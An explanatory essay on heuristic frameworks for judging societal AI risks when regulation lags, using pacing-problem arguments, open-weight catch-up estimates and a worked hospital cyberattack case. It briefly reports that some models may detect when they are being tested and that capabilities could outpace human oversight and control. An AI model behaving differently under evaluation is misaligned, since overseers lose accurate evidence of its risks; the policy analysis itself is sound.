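# Heuristic frameworks for analysing societal risks from AI when policy lags behind the technology

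## Why societal risks from AI have to be analysed quickly

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm a whole society as well as the person who uses it. Governments usually have to decide how to limit such harm before researchers have good data on its likelihood or severity, because AI systems gain new abilities within months, while a law takes years to draft, pass and enforce. Analysts who advise these governments use heuristic frameworks, which are short sets of questions, categories or rules for reaching a usable judgement without full data or a full model. Many of these frameworks are older than modern AI and come from safety engineering, environmental regulation and the study of technology policy.

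A heuristic framework differs from a full risk model, a forecast and a regulation. A full risk model traces each important path from cause to harm and estimates the probability and size of that harm. Engineers attempt this for nuclear power stations, but the calculation is still difficult and imperfect, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation. A forecast gives the probability or date of an event but does not recommend a response. A regulation imposes duties that an authority can enforce. A heuristic framework may use a forecast and may lead to a proposal for a regulation, but it imposes no duties, and an analyst can quickly drop one of its categories.

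A societal risk is a possible harm to many people, or to the institutions and infrastructure they share. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, distinguish harm to individuals from harm on the scale of a society. They find a similar distinction in a 2022 draft of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which listed harm to individuals separately from "societal harm" and from harm to a system, such as the financial system or the global supply chain. Critch and Russell also count harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice harms an individual, whereas an attack that shuts down a region's hospital records causes societal harm, including to people who may never have used AI.

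*TASRA* (a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI) is a good example of a heuristic framework. Critch and Russell sort harms by accountability, using five yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, bears the main responsibility for the technology. If not, the harm comes from diffuse responsibility, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. If there is such a group, the remaining questions are whether it expected the technology to have a major impact on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it acts for a state. The answers lead to six types of harm: diffuse responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by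 criminals, and weaponisation by states.

These questions cover every case by construction, but Critch and Russell do not regard that as a merit in itself. They point out that sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but would have no analytical value. They judge a taxonomy by whether it helps identify new risks or helpful interventions. Their own tree does fairly well by that test on attacks against public services, because it separates criminals from states, which call for different responses. But its questions are about the people who create an AI system. A gang that misuses a company's general-purpose model did not create it, so the analyst has to decide whether adapting a model counts as creating one.

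### The argument for speed

The case for quick analysis has five steps, and they are not all of one kind.

1. AI capabilities change within months. This is an empirical claim.
2. Laws, standards and treaties take years. This is also empirical.
3. Once a capability has spread, meaning that many more actors can obtain it, nobody can easily recall it. This is empirical too, and truer of some models than of others.
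4. An analysis that arrives after the spread therefore has little left to influence. This is partly a judgement, because it depends on which choices remain open and how much they matter.
5. A rough framework now can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis later. This is a judgement about the cost of mistakes against the cost of delay.

There is good evidence that AI is changing quickly and policy slowly. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, records the view of Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers,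 that the four to five years it took to write the international standard for AI risk management was far too long.

Whether anyone can recall a capability depends on how its developer released it. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has the most power to limit misuse, though the United Nations panel rates even that power as "currently insufficient". The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has almost no such power, because others can retrain the model for malicious ends and the developer cannot monitor them or cut them off. The claim that a released capability cannot be recalled therefore holds firmly for open-weight models, but it holds for a model on a company's servers only once somebody else has matched the capability and released it.

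Analysis that begins after a technology has spread is not necessarily too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and how the controls largely caught up in the end. The article counts catching up as a success only if the damage does not cause sudden collapse or permanent loss in the meantime. Late analysis keeps much of its value when harm builds slowly and people can undo it.

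An invented example shows how much the final judgement depends on such details. Suppose a rough analysis picks the right measure six times in ten and a complete one nine times in ten. The right measure prevents 100 units of harm if the government adopts it now and 40 if it adopts it in two years, and a wrong measure prevents nothing. The rough analysis then prevents 60 units on average and the complete one 36. The rough analysis does better because the delay removes more than a third of the right measure's benefit. If the late measure still prevented 80 units, the complete analysis would do better, preventing 72 on average. A wrong measure may also do harm, and with the original numbers the rough analysis falls behind once that harm exceeds 80 units. People who accept every empirical claim in the argument can still disagree about its conclusion, because they disagree about how quickly delay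 makes a measure less effective or how much harm a mistake does.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Two older ideas explain why control of a technology tends to come late, and writers on AI often run them together.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is a book about the pacing problem, which arises when a technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant and his co-editors had nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology in mind. One cause of the problem is that legislators write for the technology that exists at the time. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules that address a "snapshot" of a technology, which then changes until the rules no longer cover it. The other cause is that institutions are slow. Legislatures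 rarely return to a subject, agencies have to assemble evidence that will survive a lawsuit, and courts rule long after the event. When a US appeals court decided the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, the judges were looking at conduct some six years old, which they remarked was close to an eternity in the computer industry.

Askland thinks society can't put up with the gap between law and technology, because nobody can apply a legal principle well to facts they misunderstand. A law that has fallen behind its subject therefore leads to wrong decisions as well as late ones.

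*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, with ChatGPT as its example. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people were using it in education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and the European Union hurried its negotiations on the AI Act to deal with the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The paper adds that regulators often lack the expertise to audit what developers have built, and that the same system can move from low risk to high risk when its use changes, as when a customer-service chatbot begins to give mental health advice. Participants in discussions reported by ITU also saw safety research falling behind capabilities and technical standards arriving later still.

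David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). People can control a technology in its early stages, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". It is costly because the technology is entrenched by then. People and firms have arranged their affairs around it, and those who profit from it resist change.

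The pacing problem concerns the relative speed of technology and policy, while the Collingridge dilemma concerns knowledge and entrenchment. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma. At first it would not know what to forbid, and by the time it knew, voters and businesses would depend on the technology. A technology that develops slowly can also become entrenched, as the car did over several decades. Faster procedures therefore ease the pacing problem but do little about the Collingridge dilemma, which only earlier knowledge or weaker entrenchment can ease.

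Collingridge thought some control was possible. Genus and Stirling collect remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. They also point out that the knowledge that prevents a big mistake may come from a class of similar decisions, before anyone has operating experience with the new technology. This point bears directly on heuristic frameworks.

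According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, regulators have done well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as through pollutants from combustion. They have done worse where the causal mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people and politics reacted, or where the technology was a diffuse and weakly defined capability. General-purpose AI closely fits the last description, though an AI-assisted attack on a hospital fits it only in part. Hospitals already know what happens when their computers fail. The new part is how many attackers will gain the ability to cause such failures, and how soon. An analyst with little time can rely on existing knowledge about the damage and should concentrate on how that ability will spread.

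### Who makes the argument now

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for better evidence while the risk grows. Early action may turn out to be unnecessary or misdirected, but if policymakers wait, the right measure may come too late.

The United Nations panel put this dilemma near the centre of its July 2026 report because measurement, as well as legislation, lags behind the technology. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose much of the data that governments see. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, a growing number of tests are too easy to distinguish between strong models, and some models may detect that they are being tested. These problems weaken the case for waiting more than the speed of AI alone would, because a government that waits cannot count on getting better evidence. The panel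 still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and points to tests in more realistic environments, methods for inspecting the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. At the launch, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so this advice is Guterres's own and not a scientific finding. The panel's timetable is consistent with the advice, though, because it chose to publish a preliminary report before its first comprehensive one, which is due in 2027.

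Concern about pace extends beyond UN officials. Lan Xue, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the pacing problem "probably the greatest challenge" for effective governance, in remarks that ITU published. Such broad agreement gives some support to the claims about speed, but much less to the judgement that a rough answer now is better than a complete one later, because none of these statements tests that judgement.

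### Whether haste produces bad categories that last

Analysts who work quickly have to sort risks into categories before anyone understands them well, and a category written into law can outlast the reasons for it. In the United States, the Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in humans or animals. Its drafters believed that carcinogens were rare. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the text, and Congress did not narrow the clause until 1996. Lawmakers could easily make the same mistake with AI because, as Currie and colleagues observe, fixed categories are a poor fit for a technology whose risk changes with its use.

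The Delaney Clause is weaker evidence against haste than it looks. It reflected the science of its day, and more deliberation in 1958 might have produced the same wording. It did damage because only an act of Congress could revise it. Delay can also lead to bad law. Currie and colleagues warn that when innovation runs ahead of safeguards for long enough, a public backlash can push legislators into rules that are too restrictive.

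Settling the question would require comparing categories that governments adopted quickly with those they adopted slowly, for technologies of similar novelty. The comparison would need to cover how many categories turned out wrong, how long the wrong ones stayed in force, and how much harm occurred while the slower governments deliberated. It would also have to separate speed from rigidity, because a hasty category with a review date may do less damage than a careful one without. If quick categories proved wrong more often and just as hard to remove, the objection would hold. If how long they lasted depended mainly on the rules for revision, a review date would be a better remedy than delay. For now, the objection applies more strongly to statutes than to an adviser's framework, though legislators can copy an adviser's labels into a statute.

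### An illustrative case

In an invented example, a government gives an analyst ten working days to advise on AI-assisted cyberattacks against public services such as hospitals, benefit payments and water supply. The United Nations panel reports documented cases of criminals using AI systems to assist in real cyberattacks. The analyst has no time to commission a study, and private companies hold much of the best data. Ministers want to know how soon many more attackers will have the capability, and whether the government can respond before then. They ask whether anyone can slow its development or spread, and at what point between the attacker and the damaged service a measure would help most. They also want an estimate of how likely a serious attack is, although there are few past cases to count. On the tenth day, she has to recommend acting or waiting, and explain how ministers could tell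 if her advice had gone wrong.

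## Estimating how much time there is to respond

The ministers in the illustrative case want to know whether the government can respond before many more attackers can use AI against public services. The analyst can answer by comparing how long the capability will take to spread with how long the government will take to respond. Response time includes noticing a change, assessing it, deciding on a measure and implementing it. Nobody knows either time precisely, but they often differ so much that rough estimates are enough to answer the question.

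### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the capability. "AI-assisted hacking" is too vague to put a date on. "A model completes a simulated attack on an office network without human help" is something testers can check.
2. Estimate when the capability first appears, usually in a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time.
3. Estimate when others will have it. For criminal misuse, the important date is usually the one on which an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can withdraw the capability after that.
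4. Add up the response time for each measure the government might take.
5. Compare the response time with the time left before the spread.

Suppose a capability first appears in month A, others obtain it L months later, and today is month N. The time left is A + L − N months. A measure with a response time of R months has a margin of A + L − N − R, and it takes effect before the capability spreads only if that margin is positive. For example, if a capability appeared three months ago and takes nine months to spread, six months are left, so a measure that takes eight months will be two months late.

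The margin concerns a single capability. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state a related condition for a series of changes. They compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess those changes and implement an adequate response. If the interval is shorter than the response time, changes arrive faster than people can respond to them. For example, if a system changes every four months and a response takes twelve (again invented figures), developers will have altered the system three more times by the time officials finish responding to the first change.

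Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the condition does not establish that safeguards fail, or that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can hold back a system until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. They also note that there is no agreed scale for measuring capability against control, and that a gap may widen for some time and still leave an adequate margin, while a constant gap may already be unsafe.

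For each measure, the analyst can ask whether the next model would make it obsolete. A filter that recognises the output of today's models might stop working within a year, but a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is about as well protected whichever model an attacker uses.

### How quickly new capabilities appear

If the capability does not exist yet, the analyst has to extend a trend. The best known trend comes from METR, a US organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. METR put the horizon at about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later.

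METR's figure for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and in May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. This lower bound confirms that the capability has grown, but the analyst cannot calculate a new growth rate from it. The measure also only requires success half the time, which is a low standard for a company that wants to replace an employee but may be good enough for a criminal who can try again.

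Such a trend gives an estimate of when a future capability will arrive. If models can now manage tasks of h hours, the capability requires managing tasks of H hours, and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is D × log₂(H/h) months. For example, suppose models manage five-hour attack tasks and the capability corresponds to a twenty-hour task, so the horizon must double twice. At the four to seven months per doubling that the United Nations panel cites for software tasks, that would take 8 to 14 months.

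The doubling time can change, as it has for cyberattacks. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the length was doubling every few months, that the rate had become faster over time, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. An analyst who relied on the eight-month figure would have expected new capabilities later than they arrived. It's safer to calculate with both the long-run rate and the recent one, and to report the range.

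An AI system can also pass a test well before it can succeed in the real world. The simulated networks that AISI uses have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A bank's security team would make the same attack harder, but a small public body whose systems nobody monitors at night may be more like the test networks.

### Why capabilities spread and how fast

Capabilities spread partly because they become cheaper to produce. Suppose the cost of building a model with a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. By then, a great many firms and some criminal groups could afford a capability that only a handful of companies can afford today.

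Models also become cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that came out five months later and performed comparably on AISI's shorter tasks, cost $0.28. This price ratio of about 45 to 1 matters to an attacker, but it doesn't measure technical progress, because advertised prices also reflect commercial strategy.

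Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can catch up faster by copying its published methods and skipping its failed experiments. They can also train their own models on the leading model's output, a technique called distillation.

Open release has the most abrupt effect, because others can then use the model without paying to build it. The safeguards built into a downloaded copy offer little protection, and those on the open-weight models in AISI's tests barely hindered the testers.

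The analyst therefore most needs to know how long open-weight models take to catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at about four months for AI in general. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is more useful here because it concerns cyberattacks. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. It also had them attack simulated networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

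On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attacks than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier even then, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

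The lag changes over time. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shortened. But in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever recorded, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. Later evidence suggests that open-weight models did not do so quickly. British and American government testers jointly evaluated a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. A jump at the frontier can lengthen the lag, which then shortens as other models catch up. A range of 4 to 10 months is a reasonable working assumption, provided the analyst also checks what would change if the lag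 were longer.

AISI calls this lag a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models. This is true only for defenders who have access to those models and staff to act on the results. A hospital with neither may be no better prepared when those months are over.

### How long governments take

The time needed to respond includes the periods before a bill is introduced and after it passes, but analysts tend to count only the time a legislature spends on it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article on AI in robots and other machines, proposes measuring the delay in reporting separately from the time institutions take to respond, though it does not yet provide measurements. Measuring the two separately is still useful because a government can shorten the reporting delay by requiring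 companies to disclose incidents, even if its parliament works no faster.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the whole sequence can take. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the proposal. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as helping to run critical infrastructure, were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main group of these duties to December 2027, about 80 months after the proposal.

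The figure of eighty months applies to those duties, not to the Act as a whole. The Act's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, 46 months after the proposal, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, after 52 months. The postponement also reflected a political choice rather than a limit on how fast Europe can legislate. Even so, the quickest part of the Act took nearly four years from proposal to application.

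A law can become less effective during such a period as the technology changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rules that require risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the training threshold.

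*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. It compares a language model's scores for how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors with the views of 272 experts on how vulnerable each sector was. The study measures what federal policy covers and gives only a few examples of delay. Three measures took 435, 445 and 664 days (about 14, 15 and 22 months) to get from proposal to enactment.

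These examples probably understate how long a contested law would take. The 664-day measure concerned research fellowships at the National Weather Service and the 445-day one concerned training for procurement staff, and industries have little reason to fight either. The examples also leave out bills that never passed, the time before a proposal and the time between enactment and effect. Hung and colleagues compare the delays with the interval between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which was under 100 days. That comparison exaggerates how fast the technology changes, because a new version number need not mean a consequential change.

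The caveat about existing restrictions applies to this study too, because its documents generally exclude laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary rules on hospital safety or data security. Health care is one of the sectors where AI-specific coverage falls furthest short of the experts' ratings, but a hospital may already have legal duties that cover an AI-assisted attack. A quick check for such duties could save the analyst's government a year of drafting new rules.

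A fair comparison has to include faster instruments. In April 2026, the month of the two big jumps, the British ministers Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise. The letter needed no legislation, but it bound nobody. Emergency orders can bind people almost as quickly when an authority already has the power to issue them. Italy was able to ban ChatGPT temporarily about four months after its release because the data protection authority acted under existing privacy law.

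Governments can therefore act within weeks or months if they settle for giving firms advice they may ignore, or if an earlier legislature granted the necessary power. Creating new duties and powers takes years.

### What experts expect of regulators

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of European specialists about pace. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which runs in rounds and brings out disagreement as well as consensus. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, EU policymakers, or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and very few came from industry.

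In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and that regulatory gaps would result. Nobody thought it unlikely. But one respondent disputed the premise, calling it an old claim that regulation always lags, and one that is not universally true. On this view, laws such as the EU's privacy regulation set out values that any new technology has to meet, so they do not need to keep up with each product.

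The objection has some force for harms that a general principle already describes, such as unfair discrimination, but less for cyberattacks. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, yet the government has not prepared for many more people being able to do it.

The specialists were less sure about regulators, and reached no strong consensus on whether the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, would become a powerful enforcement agency. In the second round, 84% rated sufficient resources for the Office and national authorities as important to keeping the AI Act adaptable, a higher share than for any other factor listed. If they are right, an analyst who measures response time only up to the day a law takes effect will underestimate it, because an authority without staff cannot enforce the law.

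The 81% is about 18 people, who chose to answer a survey about their own field. Their answers are good evidence that insiders expected regulators to fall behind, but only slight evidence of how far behind regulators will be.

AISI expressed a related concern in a November 2026 letter to the British government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI wrote that it believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities on the current course "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

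Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. This went further than the sentence he was quoting, in which AISI described a possibility, and AISI had stressed its uncertainty. Its letter also concerns people's ability to oversee AI systems, which depends on technical research as well as law, so it supports acting quickly but contains no number for the calculation.

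Burnham also said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits in Britain, and WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that the department had to take some services offline. According to him, Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though better detection could account for part of that rise. If the analyst had defined the capability she is tracking as any use of AI in an attack, she would have to conclude that it has already spread. A narrower capability, such as completing a whole attack without human help, may still leave time to prepare.

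### Whether slow adoption leaves more time

In AI as Normal Technology, a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers invent it. They therefore think that comparing the pace of lawmaking with the pace of AI progress measures the wrong thing. In their view, a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effect on society, and because governments can intervene at many points along it, governments can worry less about how fast capabilities improve.

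They divide the chain into four stages: researchers develop better models, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models do little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan also used the example of factory electrification, which brought large gains only after owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around the new motors. He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

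Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the evidence that AI is spreading at record speed measures access rather than use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but the survey counted software for typing up dictated notes as AI. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

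Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They do not predict that progress will stall, and they say a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view. They think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. They conclude that governments should build resilience, meaning the ability to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw.

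They accept that they could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They also concede that one old source of delay has gone. Internet access reached households over many years as prices fell, whereas a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day it is released. Their usage figures date from 2025 and earlier, which makes them a weak guide to current adoption. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The point is logically fair, because effects that start gradually can still speed up later.

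For an analyst of societal risk, though, it matters more how many people have to use a capability before it does serious harm. Mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise their work. Adoption must also be wide before professionals gradually lose their skills or a whole health service comes to depend on one company's model. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply to all of these harms, so a government that takes three years to legislate may well be in time.

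A cyberattack on a benefits system requires only a few capable people, who don't have to go through procurement, get a regulator's approval or retrain a profession. They do have to learn to use the tools and, if they want money, find a way to collect it, but the history of factory electrification gives no reason to think this would take a small criminal group decades. For such attacks, how soon a capability becomes available matters more than how soon it is widely used, and evidence on open-weight models indicates that capabilities spread within months.

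Slow adoption would make the outlook worse in such cases, because it would also delay the defenders. A hospital that wants better protection has to find the money, buy the software, test it on machines that keep patients alive, and train its staff. If organisations adopt technology as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, attackers will often be ready first. That makes their advice to invest in resilience even more useful.

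### The time left in the illustrative case

The analyst defines the capability as completing every step of an attack on a hospital-sized test network without human help. Suppose a closed frontier model first did this two months ago. If an open-weight model follows 4 to 7 months later, as AISI's figures suggest, 2 to 5 months are left. She then estimates the response time for three measures. The two months that have passed were spent noticing the change, so she counts only the remaining steps, starting from today. Every figure in the table except the 4 to 7 month lag from AISI is invented for illustration.

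| Months from today | Guidance to hospitals | Agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the change | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Decide on the measure | 0.5 | 7 | 18 |
| Put it into effect | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| **Response time** | **3** | **15** | **33** |
| Margin with 2 months left | −1 | −13 | −31 |
| Margin with 5 months left | +2 | −10 | −28 |

Guidance may arrive in time, but the rule and the statute will both be late, and better data on the lag would hardly change that. The longest lag that AISI measured in 2025 was ten months, which would leave eight months to respond, and the rule would still come seven months too late. The rule would take effect in time only if the lag exceeded 17 months, and the statute only if it exceeded 35 months.

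She should therefore spend her remaining days finding out how quickly hospitals can act on guidance, because that is the figure that could change her advice. Two months may be optimistic for organisations that adopt new technology slowly. If they need six, the response time for guidance rises to seven months, and the guidance will be late across the whole range from two to five. She could learn more about this from an afternoon of phone calls to a few hospital security managers than from another week of reading about AI models.

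A late rule can still limit later damage, as controls on polluting cars did, provided it is not written around the models that exist at the time. If consequential changes arrive every four months, about eight will occur before the statute takes effect. A list of dangerous models would be out of date by then, but a requirement that hospitals restore essential services within a fixed number of hours would still be relevant.

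If ministers insist on having a binding rule in force before the capability spreads, they will need 10 to 13 months more than they have. They can gain some of that time by shortening their own procedures, but the rest could come only from slowing the capability's development or spread.

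## Judging whether development or spread can be slowed

Restraint could give the ministers some of the extra months they need for a binding rule. It means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development, release or deployment of a capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, held back some of their work in 2026. Their pauses lasted weeks and applied only to their own models, whereas the analyst is worried about what other developers will make accessible to criminals.

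### Four points of restraint

A capability can be restrained at four points: training, release, access and use. Training is when the model is built. Release is the decision to offer a finished model to people outside the company, as a service or a download. Access concerns which customers get the model and which of its functions they get. Use concerns what people who have the model, including the developer's own staff, may do with it.

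| Point | Who can act | How to check compliance | What ends the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or a government with power over developers, data centres or chips | Inspectors inside the company, records of computing use | The developer finishes the model, or a rival trains an equal one |
| Release | The developer, or a government that can block a launch or an export | Anyone can see a public launch | Publication or theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) |
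| Access | The developer, the cloud companies that host the model, or a government | Audits of customer lists, test accounts that try to reach blocked functions | An equally capable open-weight model, or users who get round the limits |
| Use | The developer through monitoring, employers, the police and courts | Logs of what users ask and what the model does | The user has a private copy |

Training is the hardest of these to check from outside. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model, *Same Song, New Ticker*, published in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began.

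A model's release is easy to observe, and delaying it can reduce a developer's lead over competitors. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests because its release would be irreversible, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

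OpenAI limited who could first use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It was the first model the company rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a planned general release, with advanced cybersecurity work reserved at first for a small group of testers and later opened to more defenders. This can give defenders a head start, provided that the people who protect hospitals are among those with early access.

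A company can start restricting a model's use with its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused its staff's access to a model for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

In the earlier calculation, restraint in training delays the month a new capability first appears, while restraint in release or access lengthens the time it takes to spread. A closed model showed the attack capability in the illustrative case two months ago, so only its spread can still be slowed, either through restraint by the developers who are catching up or through measures that make catching up harder.

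### Why developers race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pause proposal that Fudan University summarises uses the same reasoning. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims, so the proposal asks laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to verification.

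The table assumes that a developer benefits from racing alone. If racing alone were so dangerous that its payoff was 2 instead of 4, each developer would hold back as long as it expected the other to, so mutual trust would be enough to keep both from racing. People who disagree about restraint often disagree about which of these two sets of payoffs describes AI.

Verification shortens the time in which one developer can race unnoticed. Suppose B holds back until it discovers that A is racing, and then races as well. If B discovers this after a fraction d of the agreed period, A gets 4 for that fraction and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3d. This is less than the 3 A would get from holding back whenever d is below two-thirds. In a one-year pause, detecting cheating in less than eight months would therefore be enough to make it worse for A than holding back. Verification does not help A if B is already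 racing, because A still does worse by stopping alone, so someone has to get both to stop at the same time.

A law can change the payoffs by penalising racing. If the penalty, f, exceeds 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors catch only a fraction q of violations, q × f has to exceed 1, so a penalty of 2 works only if they catch more than half. The law also has to bind both developers, because if it binds only A, B still races and A gets 0.

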